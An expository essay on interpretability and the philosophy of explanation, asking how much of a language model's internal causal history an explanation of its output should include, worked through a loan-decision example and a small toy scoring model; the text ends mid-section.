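# How much of a model's internal causal history an explanation of its output should cover

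## What an explanation of a model's output can include

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The answer depends on the training that shaped the network, the text it received and the arithmetic it performed on that text. No explanation of why the model produced the answer could cover every step of this and still be short enough for a person to read, so somebody has to decide what to report.

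An output's causal history, a term from the philosopher David Lewis, consists of all the events on which the output depends, directly or through other events. How much of that history an explanation should include is a question for interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

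Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application, with the applicant's income, debts and employment record, and asks for a one-word decision. The model answers "Declined".

### One output, followed backwards

The last step before the answer is the choice of a token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software can either always take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. If it drew at random, and "Declined" had a probability of 0.7 and "Approved" had 0.3, a random number determined which one appeared. An account of the network could show why the probability was 0.7, but not why this applicant's draw came out as it did, because the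 draw took place outside the network.

The probabilities come from raw scores, or logits, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. A function with the name softmax, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) places at the very end of the network, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all tokens:

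p(i) = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The odds of "Declined" against "Approved" therefore depend only on the gap between their scores, so anything that raised both scores by the same amount did not affect which was more likely.

An explanation can also cover the layers that produce the scores. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model in which 32 layers act in turn on vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to the vectors twice, once through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and once through a feed-forward step, which treats each position separately. The model's activations are the values it computes along the way. The network computes the scores for the next token from the vector at the last position,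 the only one with access to the whole text.

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the prompt comes to 29 tokens, including a short set of standing instructions. Even for a prompt this short, about 1,800 of these additions would feed into the first word of the answer in a model of Gaperon's shape. Each addition consists of 4,096 numbers, so together they contain more than seven million.

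The stretch from the input vectors to the scores is the internal causal history. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, note that a network's computation graph, the full diagram of its operations, is by definition the complete causal graph from input to output. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers set by training, can easily record every step, but nobody could learn much by reading the complete record. People outside the company usually cannot even produce this record, because many developers keep their weights private.

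The input is one step further back, and it often contains more than the user typed. Developers generally put a system prompt, a text of standing instructions, before the user's words without showing it to the user. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's model Claude is thousands of tokens long. If the bank's system prompt contained the sentence "Decline when repayments exceed 40 per cent of income", that sentence would be a cause of the refusal, but the applicant would be unable to see it.

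The input may also contain text that the model itself wrote. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of this reasoning is an output when the model produces it and then becomes part of the input for every later token. The internal causal history is therefore split into many stretches, separated by readable text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, proposes measuring the longest run of computation between these readable points. In a standard transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, this measure is proportional to the number of layers. It is a property of the network and is different from the depth of an explanation, which is defined below.

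Whether a token counts as readable depends partly on the definition. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a token as a readable point if the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating human material and nobody has since changed the kind of data they stand for. Ordinary later training does not disqualify a token, even if it makes the reasoning illegible in practice. Short stretches between readable tokens therefore provide many places to look, but the words there may not report the reasons for the answer.

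Finally, an explanation can include the model's training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning continues this process on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment pushes the model towards responses that people or other models ranked higher. The fourth stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The weights stay fixed while the model answers a prompt, so the causes in training are common to all its outputs, whereas the text of an application is a cause of only one decision.

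*Pair the Dots* (2020) argued that any prediction combines a learning history with a present input, and that the methods of the time examined only one or the other. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that typical interpretability work treats a model as a static object and so does not address why the model developed a behaviour. In the loan example, the internal steps might show how a high debt figure led to "Declined", but only the training could show why the network came to treat debt that way. The history has no natural starting point, since one could also trace it back to the people who chose the training data and the manager who bought the system.

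### Depth, breadth and grain

A demand for "more explanation" is ambiguous, because an account can grow in three ways.

*Depth* is how far back from the output an explanation traces causes. An explanation that traces "Declined" to an internal signal for heavy debt, and that signal to the line about a car loan in the application, has more depth than one that stops at the signal.

*Breadth* is the number of causes at one stage that an explanation includes. An explanation that lists debts, income and employment record among the inputs that mattered has more breadth than one that lists only debts.

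*Grain* is how much detail the explanation gives about each cause. An explanation might describe the same cause coarsely, as "It judged the debts too high", or finely, as a list of several hundred neurons with their values.

Every component of a transformer adds its result to the same running vector, so researchers can measure each component's direct contribution to a token's score, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes. As an explanation, a table of all these contributions would have great breadth but hardly any depth, because it would show no contribution from a component that acted only by changing what a later component did.

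Including more does not always make an explanation better. An explanation with thousands of steps might be comprehensive, but *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as of little use to someone who cannot take in that much. Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports from psychology that people's everyday explanations mostly keep to proximal causes, the ones closest to the outcome. Researchers can go much further back with neural networks because they can experiment on every part. They shorten the explanation by making it coarser rather than by keeping only the proximal causes, and they hope that the coarse version remains true to the detailed one. Coarsening also has a limit. Mueller and colleagues hold that a good causal explanation covers the most general effects with the fewest non-trivial causes. They specify "non-trivial"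 because one could otherwise name the entire network as a single cause.

### Local, contrastive and mechanistic explanations

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) describes explanations as answers to why-questions, with different types suited to different goals. Three types matter most for model outputs, and they are easiest to tell apart by the question each answers.

A local explanation states how much each part of the input mattered to an output. For the loan, it might give the debts a weight of 0.6, the income 0.3 and the employment record 0.1. LIME, a well-known method, alters the input in many small ways, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results, without examining the inside of the network. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) uses "local" more broadly, for any explanation of an individual prediction, as opposed to global explanations of a model's general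 behaviour. The narrower sense, in which an explanation weighs the inputs and leaves out the steps between input and output, makes it clearer how much of the causal history the explanation covers.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a model produced one output rather than another, which is called the foil. It includes only what made the difference between the two. For example, a loan application might be declined rather than approved because the monthly repayments were 200 euros too high. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists a similar type, counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change in the input for the model to give a particular output. A different foil can change the explanation. If the applicant had expected the bank to refer the case to a loan officer, the reason it was declined rather than referred could be a line in the system prompt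 that allows only "approved" or "declined" as answers.

A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps through which the input led to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes this idea from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Such an explanation is valuable partly because it shows where one could intervene to change the output.

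Researchers disagree about how much a mechanistic explanation has to contain. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic", the loosest of which covers any work on interpretability. The narrow technical sense requires causal mechanisms that account for all or part of the path from input to output, and some researchers want the complete path. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that continues "ABABA" with "B". Part of the explanation lies in induction heads, attention components that find an earlier "A" and attend to what followed it. A complete account would also explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it comes to predict "B" after attending to the earlier occurrences of "B".

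The types can overlap. For example, a mechanistic account may also be contrastive if it traces only the internal steps that widened the gap between the scores for "Declined" and "Approved".

### Interventions, features and circuits

Claims about causes inside a network rest mainly on interventions. An intervention changes one part of a system on purpose and leaves the rest to run as usual, to see what depends on that part. In the loan case an experimenter might run the model normally and find a gap of 2.0 between the scores of "Declined" and "Approved", then run it again on the same application with one component held at a different value and find a gap of 0.5. The difference, 1.5, is the component's indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues write it, for a measure *m* and a component *V* whose normal value *v* the experimenter replaces with *v′*, as

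IE = m(V = v) − m(do(V = v′))

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. They warn that the choice of the replacement value strongly affects which components appear influential.

Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe two such values, zero and the component's average over a set of inputs. Ablation, as they describe it, also includes swapping in the component's value from a different input, such as an application that the model approved. The swap tests whether the component carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

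Researchers must decide how large the parts they intervene on should be. Single neurons are often a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they can treat as one meaningful unit, such as a pattern that appears whenever a text mentions debt. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from as few patterns at a time as it can. Cirillo and colleagues caution that these patterns are not guaranteed to include the concept under study.

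A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out a behaviour. An attribution graph is a diagram showing, for a single prompt, which features influenced which others and which influenced the output.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, not how convincing it sounds. "The debts were too high" sounds like a reasonable explanation for a refused loan, but it is unfaithful if the model would have refused the same applicant with no debts. Completeness is how much of the relevant causal history the explanation covers. A true sentence about one neuron could be perfectly faithful and still omit nearly all of that history.

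### Users and auditors

The applicant wants to understand or contest the refusal. Users, meaning here anyone who relies on a model's output or is affected by it, usually ask about one case. They want to know which facts counted, whether those facts were correct, and what would have led to a different answer. Much of the model's internal history has no bearing on these questions. If the bank entered the debts wrongly, the applicant needs to learn that the debt figure was decisive, but not which layer of the network used it.

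An auditor, a person or automated agent who checks a model's behaviour on behalf of others, wants to know how the model will behave on cases that nobody has tried. Mueller and colleagues show why internal causes matter for this with the example of a model that refuses a request. The model may have refused because of an internal concept of toxicity, or because the request mentioned a particular demographic group. The output is the same in both cases, but the first cause is much more likely to lead to safe behaviour on new requests. An auditor who knows only the words of the refusal cannot tell which cause produced it. Training may matter to an auditor for a similar reason, since, as *Position* stresses, an account of the training process can apply to every model the process yields.

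*Beyond Technocratic XAI* similarly assigns local methods to the people who operate a system or are subject to its decisions, global methods to developers and validators, and mechanistic explanations to developers who need to debug a model. This division is a sensible starting point, but the roles can overlap. An applicant who suspects that a bank's model penalises everyone from her district has a complaint about one decision, but needs an auditor's evidence to support it.

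### Evidence that bears on the question

Philosophical argument can clarify what makes one account more explanatory than another, and whether a longer causal story improves an explanation, but it cannot establish what happens in a particular network. Formal definitions turn words such as "enough" and "complete" into checkable conditions. Theorems can then show which of those conditions are possible to meet and how much computation that would take.

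Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by intervening on the causes in the model that it names and on those that it omits. A faithful explanation may still fail to inform its reader. Experiments with users can measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's output on changed inputs. They can also test whether an explanation helps people spot mistakes or contest decisions. Auditing experiments measure uplift, which is how much more successful an investigator is with a tool than without it. Laws and developers' safety documents show what somebody must disclose or chooses to disclose, but a legal minimum may fall well short of what an applicant or an auditor needs.

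## Philosophical arguments about how much detail explains

Philosophers of science argued about how much an explanation should include long before language models existed. A common starting point is Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986), whose main thesis is that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The thesis sets no minimum, so one true remark about a single cause qualifies, as does a thousand pages of detail. Most rival answers agree that explanations of events report causes, but they differ over whether anything besides the asker's interests determines how many causes to report.

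### Lewis on causal histories

Lewis gives the example of a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had causes of its own, which were also causes of the crash. The causal chains converge on the crash, but they can also branch. The driver's recklessness, which had its roots in his childhood, contributed to both his drunkenness and the bald tyre. The chains are also dense. Between the blind corner and the crash, the driver swerved, skidded and made matters worse by braking, and because the process was continuous, there were further stages between any two of these events.

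There is also no single right way to divide a causal history into causes. The tyre's baldness consists of the baldness of its inner and outer halves, so one could count it as one cause or two. Lewis grants only that some divisions are more natural than others.

A neural network computes in discrete steps, so its causal chains are not dense in this way, but a researcher still has to decide how to divide them into causes. The researcher could treat the result of one layer as a single cause, as thousands of separate numbers, or as a few dozen features. Each option describes the same events at a different level of detail.

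Lewis thinks that a person who says the bald tyre was the cause of a crash need not disagree with someone who says the cause was the driver's upbringing. The tyre and the upbringing both belong to the crash's causal history, and the two people differ only about which part is salient for their purposes. Other parts, such as the birth of the driver's grandmother, would hardly ever be salient but still belong to that history.

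Lewis defines the "whole explanation" of an event as the strongest true proposition about its causal history, which contains everything there is to say about that history. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could know or convey it. Real explanations are therefore always partial, and the line between enough information and not enough is fuzzy.

Partial information can be a list of causes, but it can also trace a chain or say only that the history contains a certain kind of process, such as a feedback loop. Lewis also counts negative information. If a CIA agent happened to be present when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" explains his presence by ruling out a plot. In the loan case, the statement "The applicant's nationality had no effect on the decision" names no cause of the refusal, but it may be exactly what she wants to know.

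Lewis lists seven ways in which an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory. The information may be false, or true but too weak to rule out much. The explainer may have had no good reason to believe it. The listener may already know it, may have wanted to hear about a different part of the causal history, may be unable to take in so much at once, or may be left with an earlier mistake uncorrected. Lewis points out that these problems are not specific to explanation, since someone describing Melbourne's tram network could fail in the same ways.

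Lewis was arguing against Carl Hempel's view that explanation has a proper unit. For Hempel, an ideal explanation is a valid argument from true premises, some stating laws and others particular facts, to the conclusion that the event occurred. Hempel compared anything less to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis answered that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure over the sea floor, where each coin is worth having and nobody will ever find them all. Hempel's argument does give a full set of causes that were jointly sufficient for the event, but Lewis saw nothing ideal about that set.

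Given every activation at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the arithmetic of the remaining layers determines the scores for "Declined" and "Approved". This meets Hempel's standard about as closely as any real explanation could, if the arithmetic stands in for the laws. The activations at layer 10 or layer 25 are also sufficient for the output, but none of these sets would give the applicant anything she could use.

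### Completeness as an ideal

Peter Railton, to whom Lewis acknowledges a large debt, kept more of Hempel's picture. In Railton's version, each event has an ideal explanatory text that sets out everything relevant to why it happened, and actual explanations succeed by conveying parts of that text. Railton also extended Hempel's model to chance events. The argument then derives the event's probability from laws and circumstances, and a separate statement adds that the event occurred. If the bank's software drew "Declined" at random with a probability of 0.7, an explanation on Railton's model would derive the 0.7 from the application and the weights and then add that "Declined" was drawn.

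An ideal text is harmless as a standard for comparing explanations, provided nobody expects to write it. But it does not help in choosing which parts to convey. In Railton's account, that choice depends on the circumstances of the explanation.

Wesley Salmon held that unbroken physical processes connect causes to effects, and that an explanation should describe these processes, which carry marks or conserved quantities such as energy from one place to another. According to Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, this led him to deny that the ideal gas law explains anything. The law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but omits the molecules that produce the gas's behavior.

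Siegel and Craver think Salmon was too strict, and they show why with a balloon that popped because someone heated it with a hair dryer. The gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, because it states how the volume would have differed at another temperature. But it can't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates that fact in mathematical form. We answer the first question by citing earlier causes and the second by describing the parts of the gas and how they work together.

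This distinction, which Siegel and Craver credit to Salmon, also helps with model outputs. A local explanation that gives the debts a weight of 0.6 can help explain why the model declined this application, as long as changing the debts would have changed the output. It cannot explain how the network turns debts into refusals, because for that question it is what Craver calls a phenomenal model, which describes a system's inputs and outputs without describing how it works. Siegel and Craver compare such a description to the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lewis saw some value in that answer because it rules out the possibility that someone secretly gave the patient a different drug.

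Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that more *relevant* detail improves an explanation. They require an explanation by parts to reveal some details about the underlying mechanism, but not all of them. They reject the view that more detail is always better, which critics have attributed to contemporary mechanists, the philosophers who explain phenomena by describing mechanisms. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that people have legitimate pragmatic reasons for leaving details out.

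The reply depends on what counts as "relevant". Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, observed that accounts at the time asked for all the relevant features of a mechanism but did not specify how anyone could show that an explanation included them all. One way he proposed is to simulate the known parts with a mathematical model, which can indicate whether they suffice to produce the phenomenon.

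An intervention can also misidentify the parts of a mechanism. Siegel and Craver give three cases from neuroscience. A brain region may become active whenever a person completes a memory only because it lies downstream of the regions that produce the memory. Removing a region may abolish the ability to complete memories because neighbouring tissue swells. Stimulating a region may produce memories because the activity spreads next door. In each case the intervention has a real effect, but the region is not part of the mechanism. An experimenter who ablates a component of a language model could make the second mistake if the ablation disturbs other components.

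Siegel and Craver leave open how far down an explanation by parts should go, and they know of no general rule for finding the right level. Some questions about the brain may be answered at the level of cells and others at the level of whole regions.

### When detail makes an explanation worse

Alan Garfinkel argued that an explanation can fail because it is too detailed. In his example, a fox eats a rabbit. One explanation is that there were many foxes around, and another is that the rabbit passed close enough for a particular fox to catch it. The second is more precise, but Garfinkel thought it answered a different question, which is why this fox ate the rabbit at this time and place. It also wrongly suggests that the rabbit would have survived on another path. With so many foxes around, another one would probably have caught it.

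Suppose an explanation traces a model's refusal of a loan application to a particular neuron that responded to the words "car loan". If the applicant had written "vehicle finance", other neurons might have responded and produced the same refusal. The explanation would be true of the actual run but would mislead anyone who used it to judge what mattered to the refusal.

Michael Strevens proposed a procedure for removing irrelevant detail from a causal explanation. It starts with a set of true statements that describe how the causes produced the event and that logically entail that it occurred. One then deletes every statement not needed for the entailment and makes the rest as general as possible while preserving it. The remaining statements describe what made a difference to the event.

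Suppose the model declines every application in which repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, and the applicant repays 1,410 euros a month out of an income of 3,000, or 47 per cent. The explanation can omit her name, the colour of her car and the exact figures, because "more than 40 per cent" is enough to entail the refusal. Adding alternatives, such as "or she had recently been bankrupt", would weaken the statement further, so Strevens also requires that what remains describe a single kind of causal process.

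The procedure gives a definite answer about how much to include, and the answer does not depend on who is asking once the event to explain is fixed. But it requires already knowing which changes would have left the output the same. That knowledge came from a simple rule in the example, but in a real network it would have to come from a great many interventions.

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley (2020) argues that adding information always improves an explanation, other things being equal. He finds no convincing reason in the literature for treating omission as a virtue. For example, he rejects the argument that a less detailed explanation is better because it applies to more events, since its success with other events doesn't affect how well it explains the event in question.

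Bradley accounts for the appeal of short explanations by dividing an explanation into two parts. The base states what happened, and the link is a conditional that connects the base with the event. Adding detail to the base gives more information, but adding detail to the "if" part of the link gives less. In symbols, the conditional

(A or B) → C

entails A → C, while A → C does not entail (A or B) → C. His example is an orchestra conductor who is annoyed because Bob coughed, when anyone's cough would have annoyed him. The most informative explanation has a specific base, "Bob coughed", and a general link, "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed".

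For the loan, the base would be that repayments were 47 per cent of income, and the link would be that the model declines anyone above 40 per cent. This form is useful for explaining a decision because the applicant can check the base against her bank statements and an auditor can test the link on other applications.

Bradley also warns against a kind of generality that makes claims less informative. If "poison" means any substance that disturbs the workings of an organism, saying that poisons kill is a weaker claim than saying that cyanide kills. Labels for features in a network can have the same problem. If researchers call whatever pattern precedes refusals the "refusal feature", then "the model declined because the refusal feature was active" explains almost nothing about why the model declined.

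Bradley's division removes much of the conflict with Strevens and Garfinkel, because the general link shows that the exact path or figure did not matter. Someone would still have to find that link, though, using much the same tests that Strevens's deletions require. A base containing all seven million numbers from a run would be very informative in Bradley's sense, but it would not show which of them the output depended on.

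A practical disagreement remains over what is wrong with excessive detail. Lewis treats giving listeners more than they can handle as a fault in how someone conveys the information, so a bank could correct it by keeping the full record and showing each person a suitable part. Garfinkel thinks the explanation itself is at fault, so presenting it better would not fix it.

### Hitchcock and Woodward's depth

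Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, measure an explanation by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. In their account, an explanation states the values of some variables and a generalisation connecting them with the outcome:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

The generalisation must still hold under at least some interventions that change the X's and, with them, the outcome. It need not be a law of nature or free of exceptions. Hitchcock and Woodward's main example relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives, a relation that holds only when the amounts are moderate. An explanation is "deeper" in their sense when its generalisation holds under a wider range of changes.

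Hitchcock and Woodward's sense of depth differs from the one defined earlier, which is how far back from the output an explanation traces causes. By their standard, an explanation that connected the input directly to the output in one step could be very deep if the connection held for almost any input.

Suppose that the gap between the scores for "Declined" and "Approved" follows the rule

gap = 8(r − 0.4)

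where r is the share of income that goes on repayments. At 47 per cent the gap is 0.56 in favour of "Declined", and at 35 per cent it is 0.4 in favour of "Approved". The rule therefore tells the applicant how the scores would change at any level of repayment within its range, whereas "your debts were too high" gives her a direction and no amounts.

Hitchcock and Woodward describe seven ways one generalisation can improve on another, and several apply to this rule. A second rule might give more accurate scores over the same range of repayments, or hold over a wider range. It might hold for repayments both above and below the applicant's own, when the first held only for those below. A rule that was correct at 47 per cent and at a few scattered values, but wrong everywhere between them, would not be explanatory at all.

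Whether a rule holds can also depend on how somebody changes a variable. A plant that receives a season's water all on the last day will not grow as the formula predicts. Likewise, a model might respond differently to "1,410 euros a month" and "16,920 euros a year", although the debt is the same. A better rule would hold for both wordings or include the wording as a variable.

The remaining two ways concern background conditions, and Hitchcock and Woodward regard the second of them as perhaps the most fundamental. A generalisation may hold only while something in the background stays fixed, and a better one turns that background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they also cover a fall on Mars. If the 0.4 in the loan rule came from a sentence in the bank's system prompt,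 one could write

gap = 8(r − t)

where t is the limit stated in the prompt. The new rule would also predict what happens when the bank changes its policy, provided that the model follows the new limit in the same way.

An explanation's accuracy can conflict with its breadth. A formula fitted to one kind of plant may predict its height more accurately than a theory of growth that holds under many more conditions. Similarly, an explanation fitted to one loan application might be more accurate than a general account of the model for that application and very similar ones, but fail for all others.

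Hitchcock and Woodward object that Lewis's account of explanation leaves out how an effect varies with its cause. Naming the charge on a wire as a cause of the electric field nearby implies only that the field would have been different without that charge. Coulomb's law also gives the strength of the field for other amounts of charge. Hitchcock and Woodward picture Lewis's causal history as lines running down a page from the event. Lewis can add vertical information by tracing the lines further or filling in their middle, but he has no way to credit horizontal information of the kind Coulomb's law provides.

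Lewis later revised his theory of causation so that causes influence when and how their effects occur. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that an account of explanation built on the revised theory could come close to their own, but they doubt he would have wanted such an account, since he denied that information about covering laws was itself explanatory. Their objection to Lewis seems right for model outputs. An auditor could have an attribution graph that correctly names every feature in a chain and still be unable to predict what the model would do if one feature were twice as strong.

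Hitchcock and Woodward also hold that applying to more systems does not make an explanation deeper. They imagine two neural circuits, one found in many animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail, and argue that generalisations about the first need not explain more deeply than generalisations about the second. By this standard, finding the same circuit in ten language models would not deepen the explanation of what it does in any one of them, although it might well save an auditor work.

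Bradley says his own account also has this virtue. A rule that holds under more conditions has a less restrictive "if" part, so it is more informative in his sense.

### Contrasts as a way to choose

A contrastive question asks why one thing happened rather than another, which narrows the causal history an answer has to cover. The answer leaves out whatever would also have been true of the alternative's causal history, had the alternative happened. Lewis gives the example of his visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University had invited him. His liking for good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would have been a cause of visiting the other places too, so it does not answer the question.

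The same reasoning applies to a random draw that produced "Declined". The draw would have had the same causal history if it had produced "Approved". On Lewis's view, one can therefore explain why the model produced "Declined", but not why it produced "Declined" rather than "Approved". A bank that samples its decisions could not truthfully explain why it made any single decision rather than the alternative.

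Peter Lipton proposed a different test, the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name something that caused P and had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. A counterpart here is an event that would stand to Q as the named cause stands to P. Lewis's invitation to Monash meets this condition because Oxford did not invite him.

The two tests can give different answers. Suppose the bank declined Ana rather than Ben, and Ana had missed payments while Ben had not. If the bank had declined Ben instead, it would probably have been because he had missed payments. Missed payments would then have been in both histories, so Lewis's wording seems to exclude them from the answer. Lipton's condition compares Ana's history with what actually happened in Ben's case, where there were no missed payments, so it gives the answer most people would expect,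 that Ana had missed payments.

Craver and Kaplan use contrasts to define relevance. They measure the completeness of a mechanistic explanation against a particular contrast, as Krickel, de Bruin and Douw explain in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* An explanation of why a neuron's signal peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher can therefore be complete without including everything that makes the neuron fire.

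Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel turned this into a four-step procedure. The first step is to identify the mechanism that produces the actual peak of 30 millivolts. The second is to identify the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak, and the third is to pick the one most similar to the actual mechanism. The fourth is to list the differences between these two, keeping only those that hold for every mechanism with a higher peak. The question is about higher peaks in general, so a difference that separated 30 millivolts from 35 but not from 50 would not answer it.

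The result can be quite abstract. Krickel and colleagues discuss an Alzheimer's study in which Yu and colleagues modelled the brain as a network of 90 regions with connections in five frequency bands. In patients, the regions that are normally best connected had lost the most connectivity, and patients who had lost more there had worse cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues argue that listing each patient's exact connections would add nothing to the explanation of why some patients have cognitive deficits and others do not. They acknowledge that the findings are so far correlational, so the example shows what form a complete answer could take but does not establish what causes the deficits.

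Judging completeness by contrasts conflicts with many mechanists' view that explanations are the mechanisms themselves, out in the world. A contrast such as "30 millivolts rather than more" is not something that happens in a neuron. Kohár and Krickel conclude that contrasts belong to the way people represent events, so anyone who judges completeness by contrasts must also treat explanations as representations. If each contrast instead had its own mechanism in the world, a single neuron would contain a separate mechanism for every contrast someone asked about.

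Contrasts also do not settle how deep an explanation should go. Kohár and Krickel suggest stopping at the points where an intervention would produce the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues admit that this may depend on practical matters such as which experimental tools are available, so the asker's situation still matters. The second step, finding all the mechanisms that would have produced the foil, is an ideal even for a neuron. In a language model, a vast number of different applications and internal states could lead to "Approved".

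### The dispute over explanations of AI

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook object that research on explainable AI divides its subject into small problems and solves them one at a time. Each method may explain a single prediction or component, but together the results do not explain how the trained system works as a whole. They think society needs this broader understanding for safety, and they recommend the coordinated strategies biologists use to work out how an organism functions.

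Lewis's account partly supports the distinction behind this complaint. He held that explaining a kind of event, such as the lighting of struck matches, means giving information about what the causal histories of such events have in common. An auditor who asks how a model treats applicants in general wants this kind of explanation, and many separate accounts of single refusals might never reveal what their causal histories have in common. But not every explanation must begin with the whole system. An applicant who wants to know whether a typing error caused her loan to be refused can get a complete answer from one well-chosen change to the input.

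Pragmatists start from what the person asking needs. Carlos Zednik derives what different people need to know about a system from the tasks they have to perform with it. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson treat explaining as communication, which succeeds to the extent that it enables people to draw the conclusions about the system that matter for their purposes. Will Fleisher compares simplified explanations of AI to idealised scientific models, which can provide understanding even though they are partly false. Under Halpern and Pearl's formal definition, what counts as an explanation also depends on what the person asking already knows.

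Pragmatism gives a reason to stop adding detail, which Lewis's thesis alone does not. It works less well for people who do not know what to ask. An auditor looking for behaviour that nobody has anticipated has no definite question to fit an explanation to, so Kästner and Crook's demand for a view of the whole system is more persuasive in that case.

The asker's interests determine which question an explanation should answer, but the answer must be true even if it isn't what the asker hoped to hear. Lewis imagines someone who thinks that a good explanation of any current event must show that the CIA was involved. If it wasn't, one ought to tell him so. Likewise, an applicant who suspects discrimination should be told whether it affected the decision.

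Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi try to state what explanations in mechanistic interpretability should be like, regardless of who asks for them. They define such explanations as explanations of the model itself that refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make claims that an experiment could refute. They also list explanatory virtues, such as simplicity and the ability to unify different phenomena, from several traditions in the philosophy of science as a basis for comparing interpretability methods.

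The definition excludes many explanations, including any account of a model's "reasons" that corresponds to nothing in the network. The list of virtues is less decisive because simplicity favours a shorter explanation, accuracy often favours a longer one, and the list doesn't weight them. Hitchcock and Woodward had the same difficulty with their seven kinds of improvement, so they concluded that depth in their sense has more than one dimension.

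Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it gives the complete causal path from input to output. This narrow definition resembles Salmon's demand for an unbroken process. It would appeal to an auditor, because an explanation with a gap might omit the step at which the model did something unexpected.

The philosophers who gave "mechanistic" its current meaning in their own field mostly reject such a requirement. Siegel and Craver count a model of a mechanism as explanatory if it captures some of the relevant parts or how they are organised, however incomplete the model is. Kästner and Crook also use the term for an account of how a system is organised, which can leave out many individual steps. Suppose a researcher had found the components that compare debts with income, but not those that read the figures from the page. She would have a mechanistic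 explanation on Siegel and Craver's view, though not yet on the narrow definition, and could improve it by finding the remaining components.

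## Formal definitions of what to include, applied to one decision

With a very small model, one can compare an explanation of an output with the whole calculation behind it. Suppose a lender's model takes three numbers from an application (income, debts and late payments) and makes the following calculation, where max(0, x) means x, or 0 if x is negative:

affordability = max(0, income − debts)

record = max(0, 2 − late payments)

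score = affordability + record

The model approves a loan if the score is at least 3. Applicant A has an income of 4, debts of 3 and one late payment, so his affordability is 1, his record is 1 and his score is 2. Applicant B has an income of 2, debts of 4 and no late payments. Her debts exceed her income, so her affordability is 0. Her record is 2, so her score is also 2, and the model refuses both applicants.

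### Explaining the two refusals

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, late payments | 4, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 0 |
| Gradient of the score for each input | 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Shapley value of each input, compared with an applicant at 5, 2, 0 | −1, −1, −1 | −2, −1, 0 |
| Smallest changes that win approval | income up 1, debts down 1 or late payments down 1 | income up 3, debts down 3 or a mixture that adds up to 3 |
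| Full mechanism | 1 + 1 = 2, which is below 3 | 0 + 2 = 2, which is below 3 |

A gradient attribution is a local explanation. It measures ∂score/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when the input xᵢ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The method uses the score because most slight changes don't affect the decision.

The gradient is a good guide for A. Every input matters, and improving any of them by one unit would win approval, although the gradient doesn't show that one unit is enough. The gradient is a poor guide for B because the only input with a nonzero gradient is late payments, and she has none to clear. Her income has a gradient of 0, yet raising it from 2 to 5 would get her the loan.

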